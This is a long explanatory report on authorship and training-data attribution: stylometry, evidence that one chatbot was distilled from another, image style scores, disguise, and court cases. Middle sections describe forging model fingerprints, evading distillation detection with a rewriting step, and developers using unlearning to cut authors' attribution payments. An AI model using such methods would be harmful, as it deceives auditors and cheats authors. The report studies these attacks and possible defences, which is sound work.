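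Resemblance to GPT is probably weaker evidence of training on its outputs than resemblance to Claude is. Five more recent models, including Grok-4.7, were all closest to GPT, and in the 2025 study most answers from Claude, Grok and Gemini were also attributed to ChatGPT when their true source was not an option. This could be because many developers have trained on OpenAI's outputs, directly or indirectly, or because GPT's style is close to the style chatbots share.

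### Other reasons for models to write alike

Language models learn from much of the same web text, yet Sun and colleagues could tell apart four base models, which had not yet had any chat training, 87.3% of the time. Shared data may still make some pairs of models more alike than others.

The web also contains a lot of text that models wrote. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 26.1% of the papers submitted to a large preprint server by December 2023 included text generated by ChatGPT. A developer who collects such pages will train on ChatGPT's output even without opening an account, and it would be false to accuse them of harvesting that output from ChatGPT.

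Two models may develop similar formatting independently if their companies reward the same kind of tidy, well-organised answer. Formatting seems to come mainly from chat training. A classifier that used only formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, identified which of four chat-trained models had produced a text 77.7% of the time, but only 38.5% of the time for their base versions. None of these studies tested whether similar rewards lead to similar formatting.

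Two models can also have similar styles because both learned from a third. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same public collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The accuracy of telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An investigator who compared only these two models might wrongly conclude that one had copied the other. A shared base model could also make two models' styles similar, but the two Qwen copies show that later training can largely override its influence.

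A lack of resemblance doesn't rule out distillation either. Modarres and colleagues tested three distilled models and could distinguish each one from its teacher 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. This is compatible with the ATLAS results, since a student can be closer to its teacher than to any other family and still be easy to distinguish from it. Developers can also disguise or forge a model's fingerprint.

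### Measuring an artist's style

A widely used measure of style similarity between pictures is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, and the style score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The researchers tested it on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists. For 64.6% of the test pictures, the most similar picture in the rest of the collection was by the same artist. Most errors stayed within one movement, such as confusing Monet with Sisley or Picasso with Braque. The researchers suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

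Such thresholds make sense only if an artist's works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked this with what he calls the discrimination gap:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works

The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists, meaning that their works had a higher median similarity to another artist's works than to each other. For example, the median similarity was 0.449 among works by the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, but 0.534 between his works and Sharaku's prints. The result is uncertain for many individual artists, because each had only 10 to 27 works.

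Frochte then asked four current image generators for pictures in the style of named artists. The score ranked the named artist first for 88 of 95 pictures in the style of four artists with a large positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 in the style of four artists with a negative gap. It also ranked the right artist first for only 2 of 24 real works by the second group, so the generators did not cause the failures.

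In another test, he fine-tuned an image generator on Kyōsai's works, so the training source was known. Only 2 of the 60 resulting pictures scored closer to Kyōsai than to Sharaku, so anyone relying on the score would have credited the wrong artist for the other 58. A corrected version of the score raised Kyōsai's result to 44, but the same correction left the Victorian painter Frederic Leighton at 2 of 57. Part of the problem is that one artist may work in several styles, which is why *MegaStyle* (2026) rejects artists' names as labels for testing style measures.

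### The artist, an imitator or the prompt

Even a correct style score doesn't show where the style came from. Frochte had three of the generators make pictures from descriptions of Goya's etchings, without mentioning Goya. All 18 pictures scored closest to Goya's work. His works in the comparison collection were all etchings, so the scores mostly reflected the technique that the prompts asked for. For Frans Hals, leaving out the name reduced the matches from 16 of 18 to 10.

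Comparing pictures generated with and without an artist's name in the prompt is a useful control. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) does this with the same random seed, and reports that adding a name changes PixArt's output less than that of two versions of Stable Diffusion. If the name changes the picture, the model has learned to connect it with a certain look, but it may have learned this from other people's imitations if their captions mention the artist.

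Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many of an artist's pictures a model must be trained on before it can imitate the artist. They compared hundreds of artists and found that style scores jumped at between 112 and 241 training images, depending on the model and the group of artists. This suggests that exposure matters. However, they counted any picture whose caption named the artist and whose style resembled reference works, so the count could include skilful imitations. The count can also be too low. The full name of the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa led to only 19 images, but "Mossa" led to 15,850. A direct test would retrain the model with different numbers of an artist's pictures, but they estimate that this would cost about $10 million for an artist with 100,000 images.

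A user can also add a style after the developer has finished training the model. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator almost entirely on photographs, then fine-tuned it on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In 76.2% of comparisons, people judged its pictures closer to the artist's style than those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on millions of artworks and prompted with the artist's name. If nobody knows how a picture was made, its style can't show whether the original developer or a later user trained the model on the artist's work.

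It is just as risky to infer that a model wasn't trained on an artist's work because it can't reproduce the artist's style. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and several others poorly. They cited a report that its developer, Stability AI, had excluded Rutkowski's work from the training data, and suggested that it had excluded or erased the others too. But Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had said in 2022 that the weaker imitation came from how the system encodes data, not from filtering out artists (Fortune, 2022). According to The Decoder, he explained that the company had replaced the component that converts prompts into numbers. A model may therefore have been trained on an artist's pictures but fail to connect them with the artist's name.

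### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

A company's older models could serve as controls. If its models began to resemble Claude only after the alleged harvesting, shared web data would be a less convincing explanation, although the amount of Claude's text on the web also grew over that period. Future models could provide another test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. If harvested answers caused the resemblance, it should fade in those models unless developers keep reusing old data.

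Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, are harder to explain away than ordinary style because they are arbitrary. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), each detector flagged 91% to 92% of the outputs from its own watermarked model and 0.4% to 1.3% of those from two other watermarked models. But a watermark could prove that another model was trained on the marked text only if the pattern also survived in that model's output.

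A near-copy of a particular picture is much stronger evidence that a model was trained on the artist's work than a similar style is, especially if the copy includes details that imitations and reproductions lack. The best evidence is the training data itself, together with a test that removes the artist's works from that data but keeps the imitations.

Account records could also support a much stronger test than comparing styles. Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, a provider could take each prompt from a suspicious account, generate nine more answers with the same model version, and keep them secret. If the rival model never trained on the original answers, each original has a one in ten chance of being the answer in its group of ten to which that model assigns the highest probability. Over 1,000 unrelated prompts, that should happen about 100 times, and 150 times would be more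 than five standard deviations too many. The secret answers are matched controls, like the canary strings an author keeps back, so a general likeness to Claude can't produce such a result. The test requires the rival model's token probabilities, and it may miss answers that the rival developer paraphrased before training.

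## Disguise, imitation and manipulation

Most of the error rates so far come from tests in which nobody tried to deceive the method. But an anonymous writer may want to avoid identification, a company may want its model's text to pass for a rival's, and a developer who pays authors according to attribution scores may want those scores to be low.

### Writers who hide or borrow a style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether untrained people could defeat stylometry. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without advice on how. In the other, they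 narrated their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy, after reading a 2,500-word excerpt from *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

The researchers then tried three classifiers. One used nine simple measurements such as average sentence length, one used 557 features including function words and character sequences, and one used the writers' choices between synonyms. On ordinary writing, the best accuracy was above 95%. On the disguised passages, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and only the 557-feature classifier did any better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The 557-feature classifier was generally about half as likely as the others to make this mistake.

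A writer who disguises their style only to stay anonymous may also incriminate someone else by accident. Some participants had styles that resembled other people's disguised writing, and the classifiers often attributed that writing to them when they were among the candidates.

The experiment overstated how well disguise works, because it had no control group. The researchers measured normal accuracy on people's existing writing, where several samples by one person often share a subject. The disguised passages were about a new subject, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the change of topic. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) corrected this with new participants, who all described their neighbourhood and were randomly assigned to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally. With ten candidates, accuracy was 40% for normal writing and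 about 20% for each of the other two groups, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Disguise therefore still halved the accuracy, but from a much lower starting point. Each group had only 17 to 27 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hiding was now more effective than imitation, the reverse of the earlier order.

Both studies also tried translating texts into another language and back. In the 2012 study, this typically lowered the accuracy of two classifiers only from about 65% to about 50%, and it often garbled the meaning. The replication, which used newer translation software, found that the method was roughly as effective as imitation and rarely changed the meaning drastically. However, misspellings such as "optomistic" sometimes survived the translation, and these could identify someone who habitually makes them.

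### Rewriting by language models

Language models have made disguise much easier because they can rewrite a text fluently in seconds. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used small open models to disguise authors' writing. The model first describes an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrites the author's texts to suppress those habits. The table gives the attribution classifier's F1 out of 100 and a score for how closely the rewrite matches the original in meaning, where identical texts score 1.

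| Version of the text | Blogs by ten authors: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Reviews by nine authors: F1 | Reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 37 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.79 |
| Style-guided rewriting with Llama | 26 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.71 |
| Style-guided rewriting with MiniCPM | 49 | 0.82 | 48 | 0.89 |

The versions that hid the authors best also changed the meaning most. One article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop in F1 may therefore come from lost content rather than hidden style.

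The classifiers in the table were trained only on original texts. When an attacker who knew about the method retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, it reached an F1 of 35. This is well below the 77 for the originals, but the rewriting clearly left some of each author's habits in place.

Rewriting offers less protection to people who post often. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) tested whether an attacker could match two batches of posts from the same account, using posts by 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. Without rewriting, eight Reddit posts per batch were enough to put the right account among the attacker's top eight guesses every time.

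Ma and colleagues' method generates several versions of each post and chooses among them based on the whole batch. With one Reddit post per batch, the right account was in the top eight only 2.9% of the time, about what guessing would give. With 16 blog posts per batch, the figure was 61.4% for the best version of the method, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier rewriting methods. The Reddit rewrites scored about 73 out of 100 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning. The method also makes each batch more like other users' writing, which Ma and colleagues warn could lead to false identifications.

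Text can still reveal what a writer knows or cares about after its style has been disguised. *ECHO* (2026) examined a system that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. After a language model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The correct match was in the top ten for 49.7% of the paraphrased reviews, compared with 63.4% without paraphrasing and 5.3% by chance. *ECHO* didn't adapt the system to rewritten text, so an attacker who did might get better results.

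Many people disguise their style unintentionally when they have an AI assistant rewrite their messages. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested such messages. Attribution from the original messages became almost perfect after several messages, but attribution from heavily rewritten ones levelled off at about 50% in a test with 20 bloggers. Most of the identifying signal disappeared even when the researchers told the assistant to preserve the author's voice. An analyst who finds no trace of a suspect's style therefore can't conclude that the suspect is innocent, or that the writer was trying to hide.

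Sometimes the rewriting has to preserve part of the style. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making student forum posts safer to share with researchers. It keeps the general style of a group of similar writers while weakening the marks of any individual. The method reduced the risk of attribution by three attackers on all three collections tested. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts scored at most 1.8 points lower than classifiers trained on the originals. But on posts from a large university, the methods that better concealed who wrote a post also made it sound less like student writing.

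### Forged model fingerprints

A language model's style can be imitated in the same way. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite summaries by GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok so that classifiers would attribute each summary to a chosen model among the other three. To make the test realistic, they trained the classifiers on separate documents and gave the rewriting model no feedback from the classifiers.

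The classifiers correctly attributed 85.9% of unmodified summaries. After the rewriting, they attributed 60.8% to the chosen target, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier rewriting method. They attributed only about 14% to the true source. The remaining quarter were attributed to a third model, so the attribution was often wrong even when the imitation failed.

This greatly weakens the evidence such a classifier provides. If its ordinary errors are spread evenly over the three wrong models, each gets about 4.7% of another model's texts. A match with Claude is then about 18 times as likely if Claude wrote the text as if another model did (85.9/4.7). If the alternative is a text forged to look like its apparent source, this likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4 on average (85.9/60.8).

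Claude was the hardest of the four target models to imitate, with forgeries succeeding in 39.7% of cases on average, compared with 64% to 70% for the others. Even for Claude, the rate ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news, so an analyst would need to know how easy forgery is for the kind of text in question. The forgery method's advantage over earlier ones doesn't seem to come from distorting the content more, since it remained when the researchers compared rewrites equally faithful to the source documents.

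Giving the classifiers more candidate models made the attack less successful until the researchers adapted it. Adding Google's open model Gemma to the list cut the success rate on news summaries from 70.2% to 41.4%. The rewriting model was itself a version of Gemma, so its output may have kept traces of Gemma's style, although adding the open model Qwen instead also lowered the rate, to 48.0%. The researchers then trained the rewriting model further on summaries written by Gemma. After it rewrote such summaries, the classifiers attributed 68.3% of them to a chosen commercial model, even with Gemma among the candidates. A company could use this method to sell a cheap model's output as an expensive one's.

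Forgery could also affect disputes over distillation. Someone accusing a developer could alter the model's answers before presenting them. An investigator can prevent this by collecting the answers directly, but the developer could still add a rewriting step to its own service. Yuan and colleagues tested only summaries, so their success rates may not hold for long conversations or code.

### Who can change an influence score

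An influence score depends on the training data, the trained model and the calculation, and different people may control each of them. A data provider can change what it contributes. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied providers who contribute data regularly, are paid whenever their examples rank among the most influential, and can make only small changes to real examples.

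In one of two attacks, a data provider trained imitations of the developer's model on similar data and used them to find changes to its own examples that would raise its payment. This at least doubled the provider's share of the payments. In the other attack, the provider needed only the model's predictions. It turned its examples into outliers, which many attribution methods rank as highly influential, and at best this raised its share to more than six times the original size. The tests covered image classification and text generation.

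The party that trains the model and computes the scores can also cheat. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) considered a case where that party secretly works with a data provider. It leaves the data and the influence formula alone but trains a slightly different model, in which a chosen image has more influence. Using simple linear classifiers on three image collections, they moved the chosen image to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. When they allowed larger losses, the best success rate was 94%.

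Altering the model is harder to detect than inventing the scores. Real influence scores have a mathematical structure that follows from the formula, so an auditor who can submit test examples can often recognise invented ones. The altered model's scores have the right structure because the calculator computed them from that model. An auditor would need access to the training process or its records to find the manipulation. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some training examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

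### The Dartmouth study

A developer may be able to lower authors' attribution scores without altering the data or the calculation. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FU-AUTHOR*, in response to proposals to pay authors according to their influence on a model's output. In their setup, an independent attributor holds authentic copies of the data, examines the model that produced the text, and chooses the attribution method. The developer controls only how it trains its model, and it can't see any scores and doesn't know the method.

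The researchers trained a small language model on the twenty most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. They treated five books as free to the developer and the other fifteen as the work of authors entitled to payment, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model then continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attributor ranked all the training examples and paid the top 1,000 equally:

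authors' share = average over all points of (authors' examples in the top 1,000) / 1,000

The developer's first option was to fine-tune the finished model on the fifteen authors' books, as a company might do to get more value from them. The second was to combine this with unlearning, which here means training the model to be worse at predicting the five free books. The table shows the results, with payments given out of each dollar.

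| Further training | Next-character accuracy on authors' text | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) |

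Some authors lost much more than average. Under TRAK with strong unlearning, the worst-affected author's payment fell by 88.6%, from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained a model only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the attack, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10 cents, and the rest went to Shakespeare.

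The likely explanation is that well-learned examples have small gradients. Yu and colleagues' analysis of the loss showed that a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Suppose that p starts at 0.7 for both an author's passage and a free one, so 1 − p is 0.3 for each. Fine-tuning raises p to 0.9 for the author's passage, which cuts 1 − p to 0.1. Unlearning lowers p to 0.3 for the free passage, which raises 1 − p to 0.7.

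If the author's passage was otherwise three times as relevant to the output, the scores change as follows:

| | Author's passage | Free passage |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| After | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

The free passage now ranks higher, even though the model has just been trained further on the author's work. The example shows only why the ranking can reverse, because real scores also depend on the curvature and on the direction of the gradients, which further training also changes.

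The results are less alarming for commercial models than the 62.5% cut in payments suggests. The model had only about 11 million parameters and predicted one character at a time, and the data were only twenty books. The attack that produced this cut also reduced the model's accuracy on unseen text by the paid authors from 0.681 to 0.484, a loss that few companies would accept. Weak unlearning reduced accuracy less, to 0.580. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted the authors' books during fine-tuning.

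Their evidence that the model kept the value of those books is mostly about style. They asked GPT-4o which of the twenty books each continuation sounded like, and it picked the right book more often after every version of the attack. But a character's name or a memorised phrase may be enough to identify a book, so this doesn't show that the writing was good. The model was small enough that they could have retrained it without particular authors' books to check whether those books still had as much influence, but they relied on accuracy and GPT-4o's judgements.

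The starting share of 72 cents doesn't show how accurate the methods were either. Three quarters of the prompts came from the authors' books, so an accurate method might give the authors about 75 cents, but a method that chose training examples at random would give them a similar amount if the books were equally long. The later drop does show that how the developer trains its model affects both methods' scores.

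Keating and colleagues argue that a developer could defend each step as ordinary training. This is convincing for fine-tuning, which reduced payments by less than 10%. An honest developer has less obvious reason to make its model worse at predicting free classics, and this step caused most of the drop in payments under both methods. The researchers also say their argument doesn't apply to every payment scheme based on attribution.

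### Motives, access and traces

A developer who wants to lower an attribution score controls the model that the attributor has to measure, whereas someone trying to defeat stylometry usually controls only the disputed text.

| Deception | Who may benefit | Access needed | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or imitating a person's style | An anonymous writer, or someone who wants to frame another person | The text, and samples of the other person's writing for an imitation | Shorter sentences and simpler words, or a language model's own style |
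| Forging a model's fingerprint | The seller of a cheaper model, or a false accuser | The text, and examples from the models involved | The rewriting model's own style |
| Changing contributed data | A data provider | Similar training data, or the model's predictions | Small changes to the data |
| Training a model to favour chosen examples | Whoever computes the scores, and a provider who works with them | The whole training process | Training records |
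| Further training to lower authors' scores | The model's developer | The developer's own model | Training records, and worse predictions of some texts |

Matching and membership tests can also fail when someone interferes with the evidence. A developer can fine-tune a model to complete a passage without including any long extract from it in the training data, and a claimant can submit a picture that the model generated and claim it was used for training.

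Stylometrists have tested more countermeasures. Using a wider range of features, retraining on rewritten texts and combining many texts by the same writer each recover part of the lost accuracy. A disguised text also stays the same after publication, so a better method may identify its author years later. An influence score, however, is computed for one version of a model, which the developer can replace.

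Keating and colleagues leave defences against their attack to future work. One possible defence is to replace the standard loss with the negative log-odds, as Yu and colleagues did, which removes the factor 1 − p from the gradient. Scaling all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, would also stop the attack from exploiting their size. Neither change would prevent further training from altering the gradients' direction, and equal scaling has caused errors with very short sentences.

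An attributor could also ask for a version of the model saved before its last stage of training and compute the scores on both versions. If an author's share fell sharply while the model still predicted and imitated that author's work just as well, the attributor would have reason to ask the developer for an explanation. This check would require developers to keep the earlier version and prove that it is genuine.

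## Stylometry in court and in public disputes

Stylistic evidence comes to court in cases about anonymous threats, disputed wills and confessions that the police may have written themselves. A judge may have to decide whether a method is reliable enough for a jury to hear its results, often without a known error rate. Journalists and literary scholars can name authors without passing such a test, and in a few of their cases the real author later became known.

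### What judges ask of an expert

For much of the twentieth century, US federal courts admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method. The Supreme Court replaced this rule in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The law professor Loren Selznick (2025) explains in *Forensic Linguistics* that general acceptance became one of five considerations. The others are whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether there are standards for applying it.

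In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended the judge's duty to screen evidence to every kind of expert, including those who rely mainly on experience. It also let judges choose which of the five considerations suit the expertise in question. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A 2023 amendment made clear that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Most states use a similar test, but Illinois, New York and a few others still apply the general acceptance test.

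Judges in England and Wales rely on case law instead. They ask whether the expert can tell jurors something outside the jurors' experience, and whether the field has a reliable enough basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised judges for admitting expert evidence too readily. Parliament did not pass the stricter test the Commission proposed, but since 2014 guidance for the criminal courts has listed questions much like Daubert's, such as those about the expert's data and margin of uncertainty.

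### Similarities without a name

In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), Judge Bassler had to decide whether an FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, could tell a jury that the defendant had written a series of anonymous threats. Fitzgerald had sorted 22 letters by whether their authorship was known or disputed, marked their spelling, punctuation and unusual phrases in different colours, and charted the writer's oddities, such as commas in place of apostrophes. He could not give an error rate for this method or say how many samples it needed. Only two other law enforcement officers had reviewed his results.

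Bassler let Fitzgerald point out similarities and say how often he had seen each oddity before, but did not let him name the author. He also barred Fitzgerald from testifying about Van Wyk's history with the women who received the letters, which the jury had already heard about from other evidence. Fitzgerald was in effect treating Van Wyk as the aggressor to show that he wrote the threats, but the jury had to decide whether he was the aggressor based on whether he wrote them.

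This ruling is cautious, but it admits one of the weakest parts of the evidence, which is one agent's memory of how rare the shared features are. The strength of a match depends on that rarity. Jurors who hear that two sets of letters share a very unusual habit can easily draw the conclusion that the expert is not allowed to state.

Ten years later, Fitzgerald had a master's degree in linguistics and appeared in a case about pipe bombs in Utah and Illinois. He concluded "with a likelihood bordering on certainty" that one person had written three one-page letters. He noted that the writer began some sentences with "And" and used an asterisk to mark a footnote in two of the letters. Only two of more than 2,500 documents in the FBI's database of threats used an asterisk this way.

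The defence called another linguist, William Eggington, who objected that most of the shared features were standard English and that Fitzgerald had left out differences, such as one letter's use of "we" where the other two had "I". In *United States v. Zajac* (2010), Judge Waddoups found nothing in Fitzgerald's evidence to support a conclusion about common authorship from so few documents. He accepted that there was enough text to describe similarities between the letters, but he barred the claim that the writer was a native English speaker in his or her mid-thirties or older.

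The asterisk is the most persuasive similarity, but Fitzgerald found it by looking through the letters for anything distinctive. An analyst who checks enough features will often find a rare one that two unrelated letters share, so the match is weaker evidence than the feature's rarity suggests.

Such rulings are uncommon. Selznick cites a 2002 survey that found more than a hundred published US opinions involving language experts, of which only two concerned authorship. She discusses nine authorship rulings since then. Two courts kept the evidence out for reasons unrelated to its reliability, and a third relied on a linguist's written statement before trial. In the other six, the courts admitted at least part of what the linguist had to say. Her count is incomplete, since it leaves out *Zajac*, and many cases never lead to a published opinion. These are five of the six:

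| Ruling | Disputed text | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | An anonymous note blaming a murder on the victim's sister | Comparisons by a stylistic linguist for the prosecution and a computational linguist for the defence |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (2012) | A letter in a dispute over a will | An opinion that the dead person had not written it |
| *People v. Coleman* (2014) | Anonymous documents in a criminal case | Similarities from one linguist and differences from another, but no opinion on the author |
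| *In re Masters* (2019) | Incriminating documents attributed to a prisoner at his trial | An opinion that he had probably not written them |
| *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020) | Disputed documents in a lawsuit over bitcoin | An opinion that they probably had the same author as the known documents |

In *Fahlman* and *Masters*, linguists could go further because they were ruling someone out. Ruling someone out depends mainly on how much that person's writing varies, whereas identifying an author also depends on how many other people write the same way. Disguise or heavy editing can still lead an analyst to rule out the true author.

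### Cusum in the British courts

In 1991, defence lawyers in Britain and Ireland began to use a technique called cusum (short for "cumulative sum"). Andrew Morton invented it to show where someone had inserted words into another person's text. The need was urgent because some British police officers had been adding admissions to suspects' statements.

The analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average sentence length, and keeps a running total:

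Cₖ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₖ − x̄)

Here xᵢ is the length of sentence i, x̄ is the average length, and Cₖ is the total after k sentences. A second line on the same graph plots the same running total for the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence. If 40% of a writer's words were short in every sentence, the second line would be 40% as high as the first, and the two would coincide after rescaling. Sentences by someone with a different proportion of short words would make the lines diverge.

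But no one's proportion is that steady. One unusual sentence shifts the running total for the sentences after it, and the analyst judges by eye whether the gap is wide enough to matter.

The linguist Tim Grant recounts in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that defence teams used the technique in London, Leicester and Dublin within a few months, and that it helped persuade the Court of Appeal that Tommy McCrossen's conviction was wrong. Five studies published between 1992 and 1994 tested the technique, and all found it seriously deficient. It attributed text to the wrong people and missed real insertions, and analysts could change the result by changing how they drew the graph. When researchers replaced the visual judgement with statistical tests, they found no significant effect. A chart Grant made in 1992 wrongly showed a second author at sentences 6 and 17.

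The early court victories had therefore provided no evidence about whether cusum worked. If the police had tampered with many of the disputed statements, even a worthless test would often have been right when it reported an insertion.

Cusum's failure also damaged the reputation of better methods. By 1998, official guidance told prosecutors in England and Wales not to use any linguistic evidence of authorship and to attack it vigorously if the defence did. The guidance was not narrowed to cusum until Grant and a colleague, Janet Cotterill, pointed it out while helping to prepare a terrorism prosecution in 2005.

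### A Shakespearean poem and a detective novel

*A Funeral Elegy*, a poem in memory of a murdered man named William Peter, was printed in 1612 under the initials W.S. The scholar Donald Foster argued in a 1989 book that Shakespeare might have written it, and by the mid-1990s he was sure. He relied on rare words and habits of grammar that the poem shares with Shakespeare's works, such as using "who" for things as well as people. Three American editions of Shakespeare's works then included the poem.

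In 2002 the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat showed that the poem has closer parallels in the work of John Ford, a younger dramatist, and Foster withdrew his attribution. The likeness to Shakespeare was partly real, since Ford knew Shakespeare's plays and borrowed from them. But that likeness was not enough to identify Shakespeare as the author while the comparison left out a better candidate. The case for Ford is stronger, but it also rests largely on style, so it is not independent proof.

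In 1996 Foster correctly named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the political novel *Primary Colors*, which Klein denied for months before admitting it. An analyst's correct answer in one case is weak evidence that the next will be right.

Stylometry's best-known success began in July 2013, when the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to an unknown author called Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Juola to check. He compared the novel with one by Rowling and one by each of three British crime writers, using word lengths, common words, pairs of words and four-character sequences. Rowling was the closest or second-closest match in all four tests. When the newspaper asked her representatives, she confirmed that she had written the book.

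Coming first or second among four candidates isn't very strong evidence. If an author who had nothing to do with the book had an even chance of doing so in each test, and the tests were independent, she would do so in all four tests one time in 16. If the true author always would, the likelihood ratio is 16. That would raise the probability that Rowling was the author from 50% to 94%, but from 0.1% to only 1.6%. The real ratio may be lower, because tests on the same text overlap. Galbraith and Rowling had the same agent and publisher, which also supported the tip. Stylometry worked well here as a check on a good tip, but it would not have picked Rowling out from all living novelists.

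### The search for Satoshi Nakamoto

Nobody has established who invented Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Fortune's *Who is the real inventor of Bitcoin* (2026) describes two notorious attempts to identify the inventor. *Newsweek* named Dorian Nakamoto, a Californian, in 2014, and an HBO documentary named a Canadian software developer in 2024. The developer, Peter Todd, had to go into hiding after threats, according to Unchained's *NYT Names Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto*.

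In April 2026 the *New York Times* reporter John Carreyrou named Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Back is a British cryptographer who invented Hashcash, a system that Bitcoin builds on. Quartz reports that Carreyrou and a colleague combined the archives of three mailing lists from about 1992 to 2008, on which cryptographers and privacy activists discussed electronic money. Back ranked first in all three of their analyses of the writing. He was also the only one of hundreds of subscribers with every habit they had listed from Satoshi's writing, including two spaces after a full stop, British spellings, a hyphen in "double-spending", and switching between "e-mail" and "email".

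How much this complete match means depends on how the reporters chose the habits. If they drew up the list from Satoshi's writing alone, before looking at any suspect, the match is fairly striking. If they kept habits on the list because Back shared them, he was certain to match all of them.

Back shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 hyphenation mistakes and the next suspect shared 38, according to Brave New Coin's *New York Times Names Adam Back as Bitcoin's Creator*. Back objects that because he wrote so much on these lists, a match with him is more likely whether or not he is Satoshi.

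A simple calculation shows how strong this objection could be. Suppose everyone had a 1% chance of making any given one of these mistakes in each 1,000 words. Someone who had written 12,000 words would share about 37 of the 325 mistakes, and someone who had written 23,000 would share about 67. The difference in word count would then explain the whole gap, so the number of shared mistakes means little unless it is adjusted for how much each suspect wrote.

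The *Times* also commissioned a test from Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist who had helped it identify people behind the QAnon conspiracy movement. He compared the paper that introduced Bitcoin with the writing of 12 suspects. Back was the closest match, but Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the first Bitcoin users, nearly tied with him. Cafiero called the result inconclusive. A near tie gives almost no reason to prefer Back to Finney, and one of the 12 suspects had to come first even if none of them wrote the paper.

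Back denies that he is Satoshi. He attributes the resemblances to "coincidence and similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests". The shared topic is again a problem, and a severe one here, because the mailing lists brought together the people most likely to write about digital cash in the same terms. It explains the technical phrases better than the double spaces, although many people of Back's generation learned to type double spaces.

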